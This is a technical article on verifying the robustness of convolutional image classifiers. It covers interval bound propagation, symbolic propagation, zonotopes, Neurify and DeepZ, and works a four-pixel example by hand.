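# Interval and symbolic bound propagation for verifying the robustness of convolutional neural networks

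## What is to be proved about a convolutional network

Robustness verification means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's decision. For an image classifier, the decision is a label, such as the digit in a scanned postcode, and the changes are to the brightness of pixels. Most image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across the image and combine the results over several layers to produce one score for each possible label. The network outputs the label with the highest score.

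Networks trained only for accuracy often change their answer after tiny edits to the image. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) shows a green traffic light that a network classifies as red after a single pixel changes. Testing can expose such failures but cannot rule them out. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each. If every pixel may change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, each has at least 26 permitted values, and each original image has more than 10^1100 permitted variants.

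### Local robustness and the margin

An image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, from which the classifier computes scores f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. The label is the index of the largest score. Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities, but this preserves their order, so a proof about the scores is enough.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within a distance ε of x and receives a different label. A classifier is locally robust at x when every input within this distance, called the perturbation radius, gets the same label as x. The usual distance is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel, so the allowed inputs form a box defined by xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε for every pixel i. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng,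 Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also restricts the box to valid pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1.

The box stands in for the set of images that a person would call the same, which is harder to state. Huang and colleagues include human judgment in their definition of an adversarial example, whereas Marro and Lombardi accept the distance as a simplification that is adequate when ε is small. Rotating a picture slightly or adding rain to a street scene can change many pixels by far more than ε, and a proof over the box does not cover images changed that much.

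The margin turns the property into a minimisation problem. Let c be the correct class and j a rival. The margin against j is

m_j(x′) = f_c(x′) − f_j(x′).

The network gives x′ the label c when all the margins at x′ are positive. The image is robust exactly when, for every rival j, the minimum of m_j over the box is positive. With ten classes, this gives nine minimization problems. Each minimum exists because the network is a continuous function and the box is closed and bounded. If a minimum is zero or negative, the input where it occurs is a counterexample, because the rival class ties with the correct class or beats it there. Ties count as failures so that the result does not depend on how the software breaks them.

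A network can also be robust but wrong, giving every image in the box the same incorrect label. Requiring a positive margin excludes this case, because the margin is measured from the correct class's score and is therefore negative for a misclassified image even without perturbation.

### Affine layers and non-linear layers

Most of the layers in a convolutional network are affine maps: they multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add the products and add a constant. Convolution is the main example. For a filter W of height p and width q that reads r channels, with a constant b (the bias), Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, write the value at position (i, j), before the activation function, as

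z(i, j) = b + Σ W(i′, j′, k′) · x(i + i′ − 1, j + j′ − 1, k′),

where the sum runs over the p rows, q columns and r channels of the filter. The same weights serve every position. Written out as a matrix, a convolution has zeros nearly everywhere and the same few numbers repeated along its rows, but it is still an ordinary matrix multiplication.

Average pooling replaces a block of values with their mean, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. During training, batch normalisation rescales values by the mean and variance of the current batch. After training, those statistics are constants, so the layer only scales and shifts its input. *CNN-Cert* (2018), a framework for bounding convolutional networks, treats it this way. A residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, which is also a linear operation.

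If a network had only affine layers, verification would be trivial, because the layers would collapse into a single affine map and the margin would have the form w·x′ + b. Its minimum over the untrimmed box is the margin at x minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights w. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves more generally that without non-linear activations, robustness in the ℓ∞ distance is decidable in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size).

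The difficulty comes from two other steps. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, z), so it leaves a positive value unchanged (the active state) and replaces a negative one with zero (the inactive state). The state depends on the input. To check whether it can change within the box, a verifier computes pre-activation bounds, which are lower and upper limits on z that hold for all allowed inputs. When both limits lie on the same side of zero, the ReLU is an affine map throughout the box and adds no difficulty. When the bounds include both negative and positive values, the ReLU is called unstable.

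Max pooling, the other non-linear step, returns the largest value in a block. It can be written in terms of ReLU, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Bounds also simplify this step. Tjeng and colleagues drop from the block any value whose upper bound does not exceed the lower bound of another, because the maximum is the same without it.

When the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is an affine function of its input. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise affine, and its n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

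### A four-pixel example

We can compare the methods by hand on a very small network. Its input has four pixels, p = (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5), and the perturbation radius is ε = 0.1. The first pixel can therefore range from 0.8 to 1.0, the second from 0.7 to 0.9, and the third and fourth from 0.4 to 0.6. These intervals need no trimming because they already lie within the valid pixel range.

A one-dimensional convolution with kernel (1, 1) and bias −1 slides along the pixels and gives three values:

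- z₁ = p₁ + p₂ − 1
- z₂ = p₂ + p₃ − 1
- z₃ = p₃ + p₄ − 1

As a matrix, this convolution has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A ReLU follows each value and yields r₁, r₂ and r₃. There are two classes. The correct one could score r₂ + 0.75, for instance, and its rival r₁ + r₃. Only the difference matters:

m = −r₁ + r₂ − r₃ + 0.75.

At the given input, z is (0.7, 0.3, 0), so r equals z and the margin is −0.7 + 0.3 − 0 + 0.75 = 0.35. This is positive, so the network labels the image correctly. Verifying robustness means proving that the margin stays positive over the whole box.

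Testing individual inputs gives only partial information. Raising p₁ alone to 1.0 lowers the margin to 0.25, which is still positive, but infinitely many inputs remain untested. Two features complicate the example. Pixel p₂ enters both z₁ and z₂, which have opposite effects on the margin. Also, z₃ is exactly zero at the given input, so slightly brightening p₃ or p₄ switches the third ReLU on, while slightly darkening either leaves it off.

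### What a verifier can return

A verifier takes a network, an image and a radius. It may prove that the image is robust, refute robustness by producing a counterexample, or stop with the result "unknown" because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the input is robust. The two properties are independent. For example, a program that answers "unknown" for every input is sound but incomplete, and it is useless in practice.

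Many sound verifiers compute an over-approximation of the exact set of scores that the network can reach from the box. This is a simpler set that contains every reachable value and possibly unreachable ones. If every margin is positive throughout this larger set, it is positive for every input in the box, which proves robustness. Yang and colleagues state this as a theorem and point out that the converse fails. Suppose the true minimum of some margin is 0.1. A computed lower bound of 0.05 proves that this margin stays positive, but a bound of −0.2 is inconclusive. It does not provide a counterexample, because the negative values may belong to points that no input reaches. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit even a complete verifier settles only some cases, as an incomplete one does, though a longer limit lets it settle more.

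The rules of the field's annual contest reflect the same three outcomes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers generally did not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claim of non-robustness only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample, which they checked by running the network on it. Proofs have no equally simple check, and a false proof could go unnoticed if no rival tool found a counterexample.

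### The cost of an exact answer

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on both its inputs and its outputs is NP-complete. This means that any "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly, every other problem with this property can be translated into this one, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

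Their argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables by "or". Every variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and negation becomes 1 − x. A clause with the three entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. A final node adds up the n clause values. Its output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses, so anyone who can decide what the network can output can also solve the puzzle.

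Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, identified and closed gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate without showing that it needs only a modest number of digits. Their device for keeping real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1 also fails, because it accepts an input of 0.5. The repaired proof uses the list of ReLU states as the certificate, which leaves only a linear program to solve. The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

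Verifying robustness is a narrower problem than the one Katz and colleagues studied, but it is no easier in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding an ℓ∞ adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is therefore coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

It follows that no polynomial-time verifier can be both sound and complete for all ReLU networks, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Any sound method that is always fast must fail to prove robustness for some robust images. Very little follows for one particular network and image, because Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proof to compute Boolean formulas, regardless of whether training would produce them, and they leave the average case open.

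Verification has been easier in practice than the worst case suggests. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, far too many to search all 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and found that their solver could ignore many of the units. Tjeng and colleagues verified convolutional and residual networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because a large fraction of the units were stable over the box. Sälzer and Lange explain this theoretically by showing that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of non-linear units stays below a fixed limit. Stable units don't count toward that limit, so the number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network. The four-pixel example has three ReLUs and needs at most eight linear programs.

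### Certified accuracy

A certificate applies to one image. To judge a network, researchers repeat the test over a set of images and report certified accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated ε. They usually also report clean accuracy, the share classified correctly without perturbation, and accuracy under attack, the share that is classified correctly and for which a particular search finds no adversarial example.

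The share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack, which cannot exceed clean accuracy. If a network correctly classifies 980 of 1,000 test images, an attack succeeds on 40 of these, and a verifier proves 900 robust, the true share is between 90% and 94%, and 40 images remain unresolved. A better verifier can raise the lower bound, and a stronger attack can reduce the upper one.

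A complete verifier can close the gap. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest, so exactly 95.62% are robust. Without an exact answer, it is hard to tell which of the two figures is closer to the truth. Marro and Lombardi give some reason to trust attacks. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a pool of seven attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. But they could measure this only on networks small enough to solve exactly, and Tjeng and colleagues mention several defences that seemed effective until someone devised a new attack. A new attack cannot invalidate a certificate from a sound verifier.

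### One-pass bounds and global optimisation

Methods for proving a positive margin differ in how much computation they use. One-pass methods push intervals or linear bounds through the layers, forwards or backwards, and return a single lower limit on the margin. They are fast and sound, but incomplete. Global optimisation methods keep searching until their bounds meet or the question is settled. They can search over the input, using a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the output can change per unit change of the input), or over the states of the ReLUs, using branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. Huang and colleagues observe that the computation needed grows with the number of input dimensions when searching over the input, and with the number of hidden neurons when searching over ReLU states. In practice, tools combine one-pass methods with global optimisation. The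 winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds quickly on a graphics processor and uses branch and bound where those bounds are not enough.

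## Bounding every layer with intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. It takes the least computation of any one-pass method.

Ramon Moore developed interval arithmetic in the 1960s to track errors in numerical computation, and *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) still cites one of his textbooks as the source of interval bound propagation (IBP). In 2018 two systems from ETH Zurich applied interval arithmetic to neural networks. AI2 certified image classifiers by abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values, and boxes were the simplest sets it could use. DiffAI computed such bounds during training. Later that year, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training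 Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) dropped the more elaborate sets and showed that plain intervals can work well if the network is trained to keep them narrow.

### The rules for each layer

The computation starts from the input box, which the verifier trims to the valid pixel range. For example, with ε = 0.1, trimming reduces the interval of a black pixel, whose value is 0, from [−0.1, 0.1] to [0, 0.1]. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that leaving the box untrimmed is still sound, because the full box contains the trimmed one. Without trimming, the later intervals can be wider but never narrower. If the network begins by normalising its pixels, the verifier trims the box first and treats the normalisation as an affine layer.

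For affine layers it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius ρ, which is half its width. Consider one neuron with weights w. If input k moves by at most ρₖ from its centre, the neuron's value moves by at most |wₖ|ρₖ. All the inputs can move in their worst directions at once, so these amounts add up. For the whole layer this gives

μ′ = Wμ + b and ρ′ = |W|ρ,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The bias shifts the centre and leaves the radius alone. An equivalent rule works on the endpoints: to get the lower limit, take the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative one. Gowal and colleagues prefer centres and radii because they need two matrix multiplications per layer, whereas endpoints need four.

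In a convolutional layer, |W| has the same pattern of zeros and repeated entries as W, so multiplying by |W| is also a convolution, and the verifier doesn't have to build the large matrix. It convolves the centres with the original kernel and adds the bias, then convolves the radii with the absolute values of the kernel, without a bias. Stride and padding stay the same, and a padded zero has centre 0 and radius 0.

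The remaining affine steps follow the same rule. Batch normalisation with scale s multiplies the radius by |s|. Average pooling averages the centres and averages the radii. A residual connection adds the centres of its two branches and adds their radii.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its smallest and largest outputs come from the ends of the interval, and [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent are also increasing, so they can be bounded the same way. For max pooling, the output's lower limit is the largest lower limit in the block, and its upper limit is the largest upper limit. These rules use endpoints, so the verifier has to convert between the two descriptions of an interval, which Gowal and colleagues call a slight overhead.

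The bounds are sound by induction over the layers. The input box contains every allowed image, and each layer's rule gives intervals that contain everything the layer can produce from its incoming box. So if the intervals at one layer contain every reachable value, the intervals at the next layer do too.

### Merging the last layer with the class difference

Once the intervals reach the class scores, the obvious way to bound a margin is to subtract the rival score's upper limit from the correct score's lower limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) defines a training loss this way. The resulting bound is looser than necessary, because a hidden neuron that feeds both scores may take its lowest value in one and its highest in the other.

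Gowal and colleagues avoid this by skipping the scores. The last layer is affine and so is the subtraction, so the two merge into a single affine map. If h is the last hidden layer, the margin of class c against class j is

m_j = Σₖ (W_ck − W_jk) hₖ + b_c − b_j.

The affine rule now gives the margin a radius of Σₖ |W_ck − W_jk| ρₖ. Bounding the scores separately gives Σₖ (|W_ck| + |W_jk|) ρₖ, which is never smaller. Merging tightens the bound most when a hidden neuron has similar weights for the two classes. In the training experiments of Gowal and colleagues, merging improved certified accuracy slightly but consistently, mostly for networks of limited capacity.

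### Cost and memory

Bounding one image takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, one for the centres and one for the radii. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on one graphics card, each pass over the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with interval bounds. A method by Wong and colleagues, which gives tighter bounds, took two minutes per pass.

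Memory also roughly doubles, since each neuron needs two numbers instead of the one an ordinary pass stores. The largest CIFAR-10 network in that work has 230,000 hidden units, so its intervals take 460,000 numbers, or less than 2 megabytes in single precision. A verifier that outputs only the margins can discard each layer's intervals once it has computed the next layer's. The margins against different rival classes share all the computation up to the last hidden layer, so checking nine of them takes little more computation than checking one.

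### The four-pixel example

In the running example, the pixel intervals have centres (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.1. The kernel is (1, 1), which equals its own absolute value. Convolving the centres and adding the bias of −1 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), and convolving the radii gives 0.2 everywhere. The pre-activation bounds are therefore

- z₁ in [0.5, 0.9]
- z₂ in [0.1, 0.5]
- z₃ in [−0.2, 0.2]

The first two ReLUs are stable and active, and the third is unstable. Applying ReLU to the endpoints leaves the first two intervals unchanged and turns the third into [0, 0.2].

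The margin −r₁ + r₂ − r₃ + 0.75 already has the last layer merged into it. Its lower limit uses the largest r₁, the smallest r₂ and the largest r₃:

−0.9 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.75 = −0.25.

This is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown".

Merging makes no difference if the correct score is r₂ + 0.75 and the rival score is r₁ + r₃, because the two scores share no hidden neurons. Adding r₁ to both leaves the margin unchanged as a function of the pixels, but the correct score is now at least 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.35, and the rival score, 2r₁ + r₃, is at most 2.0. Subtracting these limits gives a lower bound of −0.65 on the margin, while the merged bound is still −0.25.

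### The dependency problem

No image in the box has a margin of −0.25. That margin would need r₁ = 0.9, which requires p₂ = 0.9, and r₂ = 0.1, which requires p₂ = 0.7. It would also need p₃ to be both 0.4, to minimise r₂, and 0.6, to maximise r₃. The intervals after the first layer don't record that z₁ and z₂ both depend on p₂, or that z₂ and z₃ both depend on p₃.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates this dependency problem with a single variable. If x lies in [0, 1], interval subtraction places x − x in [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0. A residual connection can have the same problem, since its two branches start from the same values and the rule adds their radii anyway.

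This network is small enough that we can calculate by hand how much the problem loosens the bound. The first two ReLUs are always active, so p₂ cancels and r₂ − r₁ = z₂ − z₁ = p₃ − p₁. This difference is never below −0.6, but the intervals allow −0.8, which loosens the bound by 0.2. Raising p₃ increases r₂ by the same amount and r₃ by at most that amount, so it can never lower the margin. The worst case therefore has p₃ = 0.4 and r₃ = 0. The intervals combine p₃ = 0.4 with r₃ = 0.2, which loosens the bound by another 0.2. The true minimum margin is −0.25 + 0.4 = 0.15, so the image is robust.

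For any radius ε up to 0.1, the interval bound on this margin is 0.35 − 6ε and the true minimum is 0.35 − 2ε. Intervals therefore prove robustness up to a radius of about 0.058. Beyond that they fail because their bound falls three times as fast as the true minimum.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) tightens the bounds by cutting the input box into pieces and bounding each piece separately. This works because the error from dependency shrinks as the intervals narrow. If we cut the ranges of p₂ and p₃ into quarters, we get 16 boxes. The interval bound on each box is 0.05, which proves the image robust. This does not scale without some way of choosing the cuts, because halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

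Intervals can also lose the dependence between inputs before the first layer, if the allowed inputs do not form a box. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, verified a network that reconstructs images from a radio signal. An error in the receiver rotates all the received symbols by the same unknown angle. At 10 degrees, the largest angle they tried, the verifier certified 19 cases when each symbol had its own interval and 192 when they input the rotation as two numbers shared by all the symbols. Pixelwise perturbations do not have this problem, because the ℓ∞ box lets every pixel vary independently.

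### How the loss grows with width and depth

IBP loses precision in the affine layers. ReLU maps a box to a box, so its bounds add no unreachable points. An affine layer usually maps a box to a tilted shape, which IBP encloses in an upright box. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. Suppose a layer rotates a square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide as the square. A second 45-degree rotation returns the square to its original outline, but IBP rotates the larger box and encloses the result, which gives a box twice as wide as the square. The width grows by a factor of √2 with each such layer, so after eight layers the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

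The first layer escapes this, since the input really is a box and each neuron's interval is exact. The trouble begins with the second. For two affine layers with no ReLU between them, Mao and colleagues give both radii in closed form:

true radius = |W₂W₁|ε, interval radius = |W₂||W₁|ε.

The two radii differ only in whether the absolute value is taken after the multiplication or before it. Input j reaches output i through every hidden neuron k, and the path through k contributes the product of two weights. The true effect of the input is the sum of these products, so positive and negative ones cancel. IBP adds their absolute values instead. In the example, p₂ reaches the margin by one path with weight −1 and another with weight +1, so its true effect is 0 and its interval effect is 2. The two radii agree only when all the paths between each input and each output have the same sign.

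Random weights show how much cancellation IBP typically misses. Suppose every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, as at the start of training, and the hidden layer has n neurons. With standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ for the two layers, the n products have an expected total size of (2/π)nσ₁σ₂. Their signed sum mostly cancels, and its expected size is close to √(2/π)·√n·σ₁σ₂. Dividing one by the other gives

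interval radius / true radius ≈ √(2/π)·√n ≈ 0.8√n.

A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels reads 576 values, and for n = 576 the ratio is about 19. However, the formula assumes dense layers, where every input reaches every output by n paths. In two stacked 3 × 3 convolutions with 64 channels, only inputs at the centre of an output's field of view reach it by 576 paths, and those at the corners reach it by 64. With these path counts, the ratio is about 12.

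A ReLU between the layers switches off about half the hidden neurons, which removes half the paths. Mao and colleagues prove that, for wide layers and boxes too small to change the state of any ReLU, this divides the ratio by √2, from 19 to about 13.5. In their simulations on MNIST, the divisor was 1.42 for both a dense and a convolutional network, close to the predicted 1.41.

Interval bounds get looser with depth. For linear networks with random weights, Mao and colleagues show that the ratio grows by at least the two-layer factor with every two layers. Seven layers of width 576 would make the intervals at least 19³, or about 7,000, times too wide. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) find that when layers only rotate or reflect their input, the interval radius grows by a factor of 0.8√n at every layer, while the radius of the smallest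 box around the true output does not grow with depth.

### Measurements on convolutional networks

These results are for random weights, and training changes the weights. Unless training creates much agreement between the signs of the paths, a deep CNN trained in the ordinary way should have intervals hundreds or thousands of times too wide. The radius at which IBP could certify an image would then be smaller than its true robust radius by roughly the same factor. For an image that is robust up to 2/255, a factor of 1,000 would leave a certified radius far below one grey level.

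Measurements mostly support this. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by the interval radius, so 1 means IBP is exact. At initialisation, in a seven-layer CNN for CIFAR-10, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, with or without ReLUs. They also measured four-layer CNNs after adversarial training, which uses the worst inputs an attack finds and computes no bounds. Tightness was 0.001 for attacks of size 2/255 and 0.007 for 8/255, so the intervals were roughly 1,000 and 140 times too wide. A network of the same design trained on interval bounds at 2/255 reached 0.803.

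The difference between adversarial and ordinary training seems to matter little here. Mao and colleagues varied the attack size on a three-layer CNN from 0.05 down to 0.00001, where the attack hardly alters the images, and adversarial training barely affected tightness at any size. A second reservation is that they measured tightness for extremely small boxes, in which no ReLU changes state. They checked this approximation against exact computations on a small MNIST network and found errors of at most 0.5% up to ε = 0.05, and 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

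Krukowski and colleagues took points near the decision boundaries of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and compared the interval outputs with the spread of outputs from 1,000 random inputs in the same box. On the ordinarily trained CNNs, IBP soon returned the interval from 0 to 1 for a class probability, which is the entire possible range. An alternative that tracks linear dependencies stayed close to the sampled spread on the medium and large MNIST networks, which shows that the width came mainly from the method and not from the networks. The experiment does not show how many test images IBP would certify, because points near a boundary are the hardest to certify and many of these were blends of two images instead of real ones.

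*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports that interval widths grow explosively from layer to layer in an untrained CNN with a standard initialisation, and smaller initial weights can keep them steady. But smaller weights also shrink the true output range by the same factor, so tightness stays the same, as Mao and colleagues point out.

### Where verifiers still use intervals

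Plain intervals on their own now mainly certify networks trained for that purpose. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) still lists IBP among current bound propagation methods because it is fast, and calls the dependency problem a fundamental issue for such methods. Le and colleagues rank IBP as the fastest and loosest of the current methods and note that its bounds often become useless on deep networks.

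Larger verifiers use intervals as a first pass. Tighter methods enclose each unstable ReLU between straight lines, and they need pre-activation bounds to draw those lines. The version of α-CROWN that Le and colleagues describe first computes one interval per layer with IBP, then replaces these with tighter bounds as it proceeds. The first layer's intervals are already exact, as they are for z₁, z₂ and z₃ in the example. In deeper layers, intervals that are too wide make stable ReLUs look unstable, and every such mistake adds error to the methods that rely on these intervals.

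## Carrying symbolic expressions forward through the layers

Forward symbolic propagation stores each neuron's value as a linear expression in the pixels, such as p₁ + p₂ − 1, and passes these expressions from layer to layer. An expression shows how the value depends on each pixel, whereas an interval gives only the value's range. When a later neuron combines two expressions that contain the same pixel, the coefficients add with their signs, so opposite contributions cancel. The verifier computes a numeric bound from an expression only when it needs one.

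### Affine layers and stable ReLUs

A weighted sum of linear expressions is also linear, so affine layers add no approximation error. The verifier bounds each expression over the input box as it would bound a purely affine network, which gives the true radius |W₂W₁|ε for two affine layers.

An active ReLU passes its expression on unchanged, and an inactive one replaces it with 0. If every ReLU is stable, the bounds on the margins are therefore exact. Tighter bounds show more ReLUs to be stable, which keeps the expressions exact through more layers.

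Yang and colleagues compared the methods on a fully connected MNIST network with 1,200 ReLUs in six layers. With their smallest perturbation, intervals determined the state of 472 ReLUs and symbolic expressions determined 1,176. Planet, a much slower verifier that combines linear approximation with a logical search, determined 1,189. With their largest perturbation, intervals determined 181, symbolic expressions 250 and Planet 772. Symbolic expressions help most when few ReLUs are unstable, and too many were unstable at the largest perturbation.

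In the four-pixel example, the first two ReLUs are active, so r₁ = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and r₂ = p₂ + p₃ − 1. Substituting them into the margin cancels p₂:

m = −p₁ + p₃ − r₃ + 0.75.

This recovers one of the two losses of 0.2 that intervals caused. The other involves r₃, whose ReLU is unstable.

### Replacing an unstable ReLU with numbers

No single linear expression equals max(0, z) when z can take either sign. The simplest remedy, used by the ReluVal verifier introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, is to discard the expression at that neuron. ReluVal stores two expressions per neuron, one that bounds its value from below and one that bounds it from above. The lower expression of the next neuron combines the lower expressions of inputs with positive weights and the upper expressions of inputs with negative weights. The two expressions coincide until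 the first unstable ReLU, where ReluVal replaces them with the constants 0 and u, the upper pre-activation bound.

For r₃ these constants are 0 and 0.2. The lower expression for the margin becomes −p₁ + p₃ − 0.2 + 0.75, and its minimum is

−1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.75 = −0.05.

The bound has improved from −0.25, but the result is still "unknown". *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* reports that symbolic intervals removed 85.67% of the error that plain intervals made in the output bounds in its tests. ReluVal combines symbolic intervals with repeated splitting of the input box. On an MNIST network, it proved 39.4% of 5,000 randomly chosen test images robust when each pixel could change by up to 5 grey levels.

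### Giving it a variable of its own

Yang and colleagues replace the output of an unstable ReLU with a new variable, s, which ranges over [0, u]. Later layers treat s as if it were another pixel. In the running example, s lies in [0, 0.2] and the margin becomes

m = −p₁ + p₃ − s + 0.75.

The minimum is again −0.05, because r₃ appears only once. The fresh variable s helps when several later neurons use the same unstable ReLU. Suppose another layer computes a = r₃ + 1 and b = r₃ + 0.5, and the output is a − b, which is always 0.5. The variable s cancels in the subtraction, so the verifier obtains exactly 0.5. ReluVal keeps only the constant bounds 0 and 0.2 for r₃, so it bounds a by [1, 1.2], b by [0.5, 0.7] and the difference by [0.3, 0.7].

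Representing a ReLU's output with a fresh variable preserves how later values depend on that output, but not how the output depends on the pixels. The second loss of 0.2 therefore remains in the example.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps part of this link. It describes each neuron by a centre and a sum of noise terms,

α₀ + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …,

where every e ranges over [−1, 1] and different neurons may share the same noise terms. The input box is itself a zonotope, with p₁ = 0.9 + 0.1e₁ and so on for the other pixels, and affine layers map zonotopes exactly.

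*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied zonotopes to fully connected and convolutional networks. At a ReLU, AI2 treats the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately and encloses both results in one zonotope, an operation that program analysts call a join. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) criticises this general-purpose operation as slow and imprecise, and presents a system, DeepZ, that uses a rule made for ReLU instead.

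DeepZ encloses the graph of the ReLU between l and u, the lower and upper pre-activation bounds, in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ. For slopes up to u/(u − l), the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For steeper slopes it is λ·(−l)·(u − l), which grows with λ. The smallest area is therefore at λ = u/(u − l), and the output becomes

r = λz + μ + μe, with μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

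where e is a new noise term. The verifier substitutes the expression for z, so r still depends on the pixels.

For z₃ the bounds are −0.2 and 0.2, which give λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.05. The rule replaces r₃ with 0.5(p₃ + p₄ − 1) + 0.05 + 0.05e, and the margin becomes

m = −p₁ + 0.5p₃ − 0.5p₄ + 1.2 − 0.05e.

Its minimum is −1.0 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.05 = 0.05. This is positive, so DeepZ proves the image robust.

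Using a fresh variable is equivalent to setting the parallelogram's slope to 0, which makes it a rectangle of height u. For r₃, the rectangle has an area of 0.08, while DeepZ's parallelogram has an area of 0.04. But a smaller area does not guarantee a better bound on the margin. DeepZ's expression for r₃ ranges from −0.1 to 0.2, so it includes negative values that no ReLU can return. If r₃ entered the margin with a plus sign, the fresh variable would give the exact minimum, 0.15, and DeepZ would give only 0.05.

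### Neurify's two linear bounds

ReluVal's successor, Neurify, also keeps part of the dependence on the pixels. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, call its rule symbolic linear relaxation. As in ReluVal, each neuron has a lower and an upper expression. While the two coincide at z, an unstable ReLU turns them into

λz ≤ r ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

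These lines are the sloping sides of DeepZ's parallelogram. When the lower and upper expressions for z differ, Neurify computes a separate slope for each expression from its own limits.

The error at one ReLU is at most −ul/(u − l), whereas replacing the expression with numbers can introduce an error of u. For r₃ these errors are 0.1 and 0.2. Neurify and DeepZ both obtain a bound of 0.05 on the margin, but Neurify's two expressions do not record that two later neurons deviate from λz by the same amount. In the example with a and b, Neurify therefore obtains [0.4, 0.6] for the difference, whereas DeepZ's shared noise term cancels and leaves exactly 0.5.

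| Method | Replacement for r₃ | Lower bound on m | Range computed for a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 0.2] | −0.25 | [0.3, 0.7] |
| ReluVal | constants 0 and 0.2 | −0.05 | [0.3, 0.7] |
| Fresh variable | s in [0, 0.2] | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Neurify | between 0.5z₃ and 0.5z₃ + 0.1 | 0.05 | [0.4, 0.6] |
| DeepZ | 0.5z₃ + 0.05 + 0.05e | 0.05 | 0.5 |

For any radius ε up to 0.1, DeepZ and Neurify give a lower bound of 0.35 − 3ε on the margin, and ReluVal and the fresh variable give 0.35 − 4ε. The fresh variable therefore certifies the image up to a radius of 0.0875, compared with about 0.058 for intervals.

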